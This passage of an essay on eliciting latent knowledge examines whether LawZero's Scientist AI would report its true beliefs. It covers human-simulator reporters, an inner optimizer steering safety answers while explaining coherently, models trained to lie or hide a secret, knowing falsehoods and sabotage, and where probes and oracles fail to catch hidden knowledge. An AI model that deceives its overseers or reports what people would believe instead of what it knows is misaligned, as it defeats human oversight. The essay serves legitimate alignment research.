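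The researchers could repeat the test with flaws that are increasingly hard for people to find, and leave all verified program outputs out of the training data. If the Predictor still reported flaws that no engineer in its records would have noticed, that would be good evidence that its factual answers don't simply follow the opinions it learned from. The researchers can only use flaws that they are able to find themselves.

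## Whether the model reasons through the statements it can be asked about

The Predictor can answer a question in a single pass through the network, or by combining its probabilities for statements that the Explainer proposes, such as "someone stole the diamond". Bengio and colleagues compare the first route to fast intuition and the second to slow, explicit reasoning.

If the Predictor uses such statements to work out what happened, a user who asks about the theft is asking about something that goes into its predictions. But the Predictor might instead work out what happened in the network's *hidden layers*, the stages of computation between input and output. The statements could then be a separate account that it produces only when someone asks.

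### What honesty costs in each case

In the earlier invented example, translating the system's own model of the world into human concepts took 1 million bits, while connecting factual questions to its existing model of human judgement took 1,000 bits, so a simplicity penalty favoured the human simulator. But if the Predictor infers a theft by giving a high probability to "someone stole the diamond", it has already done the translation to make its predictions, and the direct reporter only has to return that probability.

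The human simulator also gets cheaper, because a system that reasons in statements will probably have one for "people would conclude that someone stole the diamond". The simulator then needs only a rule that sends factual questions to that statement instead. If the rule takes 20 bits, the costs are:

| Where the work happens | Extra bits for the direct reporter | Extra bits for the human simulator | Shorter option |
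|---|---|---|---|
| In named statements | 0 | 20 | Direct reporter, by 20 bits |
| In hidden layers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Human simulator, by 999,000 bits |

Under a simplicity prior, a 20-bit lead makes the direct reporter about a million times more probable than the human simulator. Fifteen or twenty bits of misleading evidence could remove most of that lead, whereas the human simulator's lead in the second row would take a great deal of evidence to overcome.

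Computing time should follow a similar pattern. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't look up a probability it computed earlier. But if many of its predictions require the probability of a theft, its weights will contain a quick way to compute it, which the direct reporter can use.

A real system might reason about ordinary thefts in statements and about unfamiliar attacks in hidden layers. The direct reporter would then need a new translation only for the unfamiliar attacks, which the owner most needs to hear about.

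### Why an explanation has to help

Bengio and colleagues argue that training will keep the statements connected to the reasoning that produces the answer. The Explainer has to name the latent variables it relies on, and the Predictor's probabilities for them are used to calculate the final answer, so training on errors in that answer also changes the statements' probabilities. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent with one another, and the error score will penalise this.

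Suppose the Predictor gives "someone stole the diamond" a probability of 3%. It thinks the vault's insurer will record a loss with probability 90% if there was a theft and 2% if there wasn't. The probability of a recorded loss is then

0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 4.6%.

If the hidden layers have detected signs of the theft, the single-pass answer might be 87%. Training should penalise the disagreement between this answer and the calculated one. Raising the probability of theft to 97% would remove the disagreement, because the calculation would then also give about 87%.

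However, the Explainer could propose an irrelevant statement, such as "the vault door is grey". If the Predictor gives a loss the same 87% probability whether or not the door is grey, the calculation returns 87% and every probability is consistent, even though all the reasoning happened in the hidden layers. Requirement 4.6, which puts the truth of any asserted claim among the explanations, doesn't prevent this, because a required statement can also have no effect on the prediction.

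LawZero can reply that the Explainer is supposed to learn which statements are relevant, and that irrelevant ones would not improve its predictions. This is a good reply when the network can't find the answer in a single pass, because relevant statements then make its answer more accurate. But if a single pass is enough, the answer is equally accurate whether the statements are relevant or not.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the network may hold beliefs it can't put into statements. The remaining danger they describe is an *inner optimizer*, a goal-directed process that training might accidentally create in the network. This process could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would either show up in the explanations or require a sustained pattern of errors, which would raise the error score.

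That argument is about deception with a purpose, which an idle explanation doesn't need. The hidden layers could represent the theft correctly while the named statement gave the probability that people would notice a theft.

### Thinking with a human's model

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a stricter arrangement for ARC's vault example, in which the AI must do part of its thinking inside a simulated human's model of the world. A bad translation would then spoil its predictions.

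Suppose the AI has 90 steps to predict the video. The AI works on the prediction for 30 steps, and a component called the encoder translates its progress into the human's model. The simulated human thinks for 30 steps, a decoder translates the result back, and the AI finishes the prediction in the last 30. The encoder then translates the AI's conclusions into the human's model, and a reporter reads the answer to the owner's question from that model.

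An encoder that only made the simulated human believe that all was well would waste a third of the thinking time. Turner would also randomly vary when the handover happens and what share of the steps the human gets. This would make it hard for the encoder to distinguish translating for help with the prediction from translating to answer a question, so it would have little opportunity to be accurate in one case and misleading in the other.

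Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a counterexample. The encoder could compute what extra cameras in the vault would show and give those imaginary videos to the simulated human. The videos would be accurate and help with the prediction. But a good enough trick would fool the imaginary cameras too, and the simulated human would conclude that the diamond was safe. Turner accepted the counterexample and thought it 90% likely that no simple design avoids every problem of this kind.

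Scientist AI's statements resemble the simulated human's model in Turner's design, because in both designs the translation is meant to help with prediction. Turner's design has the advantage that its human model is fixed in advance, so "diamond" means what it means to the person, whereas Scientist AI's Predictor has to learn what its statements mean. Hubinger's counterexample applies to both designs. The Predictor could reason with true and useful statements about what various instruments would show, and "the diamond is there" could come to summarise those statements.

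### The price of thinking in words

A system may predict less well if it has to reason in human terms, because gradient descent may find better models that people wouldn't understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without considering what individual people want or believe. Somebody could in principle translate its forecasts into claims about individuals, but the AI would not need those claims to make its forecasts.

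They also require a solution to be *competitive*, meaning that it adds only a little to the computation needed to train the same AI without it. Adding a reporter to a finished predictor might meet this requirement. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much computation as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's share raises the total by about 9%. But changing how the predictor reasons could make all its predictions worse, and developers who didn't make that change would then have the more capable system.

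LawZero's closest reply is Claim 4.9, the claim that a Predictor could also be used for ordinary next-word prediction, if it approximates its target well, by asking it about each possible next word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, predicting one word this way would take 100,000 queries, so the claim is about the information the Predictor contains, not how efficiently it could generate text.

Claim 4.9 also doesn't restrict how the network computes its probabilities, so the Predictor can use whatever hidden representations gradient descent finds. That answers ARC's objection about capability, but it allows the reasoning to happen in hidden layers, and a reporter may then need less computation to simulate human judgement than to translate that reasoning. If LawZero forced every prediction to go through statements, the Predictor would already have done the translation, but Claim 4.9 would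 no longer show that the system kept its capability.

A compromise would be to let the network compute freely but require it to answer safety questions by both routes. The guardrail could block a plan whenever the two answers differed widely, as 4.6% and 87% do. This would catch hidden knowledge that affected the single-pass answer. It would miss a theft that the network represented correctly if both routes gave human opinion.

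### What language models do in words

Experiments on existing language models suggest that some of their reasoning uses concepts they could name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a technique called the Jacobian lens, which finds the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The researchers call these representations the *J-space*. They found that the model could report the contents of the J-space and use them for intermediate steps in reasoning that it did not write out.

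In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space of the company's model Claude, the model can then recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The J-space played no part in most of what the model did, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

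On this evidence, a Predictor that pieced together a theft from several records might well use a concept like "theft" along the way, and answering honestly would then take little extra computation. It might not use such a concept if it recognised a doctored video directly, without intermediate steps. Concepts are also less specific than statements. For example, "diamond" could be active both when the model infers where the diamond is and when it infers where people think it is.

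Another experiment shows a kind of problem that a network can fail to solve without writing out its reasoning. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) described an ant's moves on a grid to language models and asked whether the ant ended up at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the models could not tell from the position alone whether it was correct.

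On long paths, a linear probe trained on the model's internal activity ranked a random correct endpoint above a random false one only 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On paths of two or three moves, it did so 70% of the time. The model's internal activity seems not to have contained the answers to the longer problems, at least in a form that a linear probe could read.

This partly supports LawZero. If a problem needs more steps than a single pass allows, the system can use writing to work through the steps, not just to describe the solution. But a more capable network can do more steps without writing them down, so fewer problems may require written statements as the Predictor improves.

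### Looking for beliefs inside a network

If a network's answers leave out information it has, researchers might find that information in the network's internal activity. Google DeepMind researcher Vikrant Varma told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024) that researchers try this because people can train a network to produce outputs that look good to them, but don't know how it computes those outputs or how it will behave in a new situation.

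Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method called *contrast-consistent search* in 2022. It looks for a probe whose answers behave like truth values, without using any labels. Let *p* be the probe's score for a claim and *q* its score for the opposite claim. The method makes the following penalty as small as possible:

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. If a probe gives 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one, the penalty is zero. If it gives 0.5 to everything, the penalty is 0.25.

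The test does not single out truth, because many other properties also belong to exactly one of two opposite claims. If a character called Alice has an opinion on every question, a probe that gives 1 to whatever she believes and 0 to the opposite also has a penalty of zero, even if she is always wrong. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the test. When they added a character's opinion to the prompts, the method often found that opinion instead of the truth.

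Probes trained with labels have done better. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned their quirky models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe learned from prompts without Bob, where the models were truthful. It recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. The models therefore kept much of the information needed for a correct answer while giving a wrong one, though the researchers had trained them to do both.

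*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond yes-or-no probes. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary language. One test used a model trained to play a game in which it must lead the user to a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the word and the model's aim. Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better on tests very unlike their training.

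An activation oracle is close to what ARC means by a reporter, and it has a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text that the first model was reading and then answering from the text alone. The human simulator does the same with the vault's video. Part of the standard training has the oracle predict the words before or after the activity it receives, which gives it practice at reconstructing text. The researchers consider this task a weakness of the training and expect the largest improvements to come from replacing it with a better one.

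*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate oracle. The researchers hope the persona can draw on the model's internal states directly, and they cite evidence that a model explains its own computations better than other models do. Direct access would make honest reporting easier, but a persona trained on answers people could check might still report what those people would believe.

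### Knowledge that the answer almost contained

A model sometimes appears to have hidden knowledge only because the cut-off between its "yes" and "no" answers is poorly chosen. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a single change of meaning made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe on its internal activity ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time, even for types of argument the probe had not been trained on.

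The researchers then looked at the last step before the answer, where the model gives separate scores to "yes" and "no". The model scored "yes" higher than "no" for all the conclusions, but the difference between the scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off for a "yes" answer to a position chosen using only other types of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

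In the small model, the probe ranked the conclusions 7.6 percentage points better than the difference between the two scores did, but in a larger model with 8 billion parameters it was only 0.8 points better. Gekhman and colleagues had reported in 2025 that, on factual questions, scores taken from inside models were 40% better than those taken from their output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues show that a simple comparison between a probe and a model's answers can greatly exaggerate such gaps, though they don't claim that all of them are an illusion. When models wrote free-form answers, a method that used ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes.

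This helps Scientist AI somewhat, because it returns a probability and not just "yes" or "no". Suppose the Predictor gives 1% weight to the truth reading of "this program has a flaw" and 99% to the belief reading. On the truth reading, the statement has probability 97% for a flawed program and 0.1% for a sound one, but on the belief reading it has probability 5% for both. The Predictor would return about 5.9% for the flawed program and 5.0% for the sound one. A guardrail with a cut-off at 10% would approve both programs, while one with a cut-off at 5.5% would approve only the sound one. LawZero could look for such a cut-off using programs with known flaws, but it would still have to show that the same cut-off worked for other kinds of question.

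### Stated beliefs and beliefs in use

In strategic games, a model's reports about the situation can be less accurate than its internal representations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asks models for their beliefs about hidden features of a game and compares the answers with beliefs that probes read from the models' internal activity. The probes were more accurate in every game tested. The researchers warn that tests that rely on a model's stated probabilities may underestimate what it can represent. They treat it as a separate question whether these internal beliefs affect the model's choice of action.

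A model's stated belief is harder to compare with the one it used when the model is asked about it afterwards. Luo and colleagues had a model choose a secret for a guessing game, asked it at several points in the conversation what it had chosen, and took changes in the answer as changes in its belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the question adds new text, which can itself change the answer, so a later report is poor evidence of what the model had settled on before.

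The same applies when a user asks the Predictor about the diamond after it has predicted the vault's footage. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it computes its answer anew and could use a different estimate of the diamond's location than the one it used to predict the footage.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) has the narrower target of what the researchers call a *knowing falsehood*, a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. They report that probes can detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model does not put into words. They admit that it is hard to say in general what a model believes, and one of their criteria is that the model's context contains clear evidence, such as a tool's output stating the fact.

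That criterion works well for catching a model that lies about something researchers can see for themselves. It is less useful for ELK, because if the records clearly showed that the diamond was gone, a person reading them would conclude that, and so a human simulator would give the right answer.

### What a gap would show about Scientist AI

Researchers could look for hidden knowledge in a trained Predictor by using the software test from the previous section, with 1,000 programs that engineers approved and 50 flaws that they missed. They would compare the Predictor's own probabilities with those of a probe trained on other programs. Villuri and colleagues' distinctions suggest how to interpret the results:

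| Do the Predictor's probabilities separate flawed programs from sound ones? | Does the probe? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, but it calls all of them probably sound | Yes | The knowledge reaches the answer, but the cut-off or scale is wrong |
| No | Yes | The knowledge does not reach the answer |
| No | No | The network has no such knowledge, or the probe can't read it |

The result in the second row would be strong evidence against the claim that the Predictor reports its own beliefs. One would expect this result if the statement "this program works" had come to mean that the engineers think the program works. Bengio's fallback position allows the Predictor to leave information out of its answers, so the result would not refute that position if the Predictor gave the flawed programs about a 50% chance of working. An answer of 95% would refute it, because the Predictor would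 be confidently wrong even though its network contained the information needed to do better.

The researchers would still have to show that the Predictor itself had this knowledge, because a probe might find flaws by picking up simple features of the code that the network records but never uses to judge whether a program works. *Rift* (2026) tests whether lying leaves an internal trace by comparing a model that knows the truth and lies with a "naive liar" that learned the same wrong answers without any honest training. A similar control for Scientist AI could be a second Predictor whose training records contained the engineers' approvals but nothing about how programs behave. If the probe worked equally well on both, it would probably be detecting features of the code rather than a belief that the first Predictor had failed to report.

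Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, because the probe might have missed knowledge stored in a more complicated form. For the vault, even a successful probe would be hard to interpret, because its labels would come from discovered thefts. It could learn to detect only thefts that people would discover, and so give the same wrong answer as the Predictor about a perfect fake.
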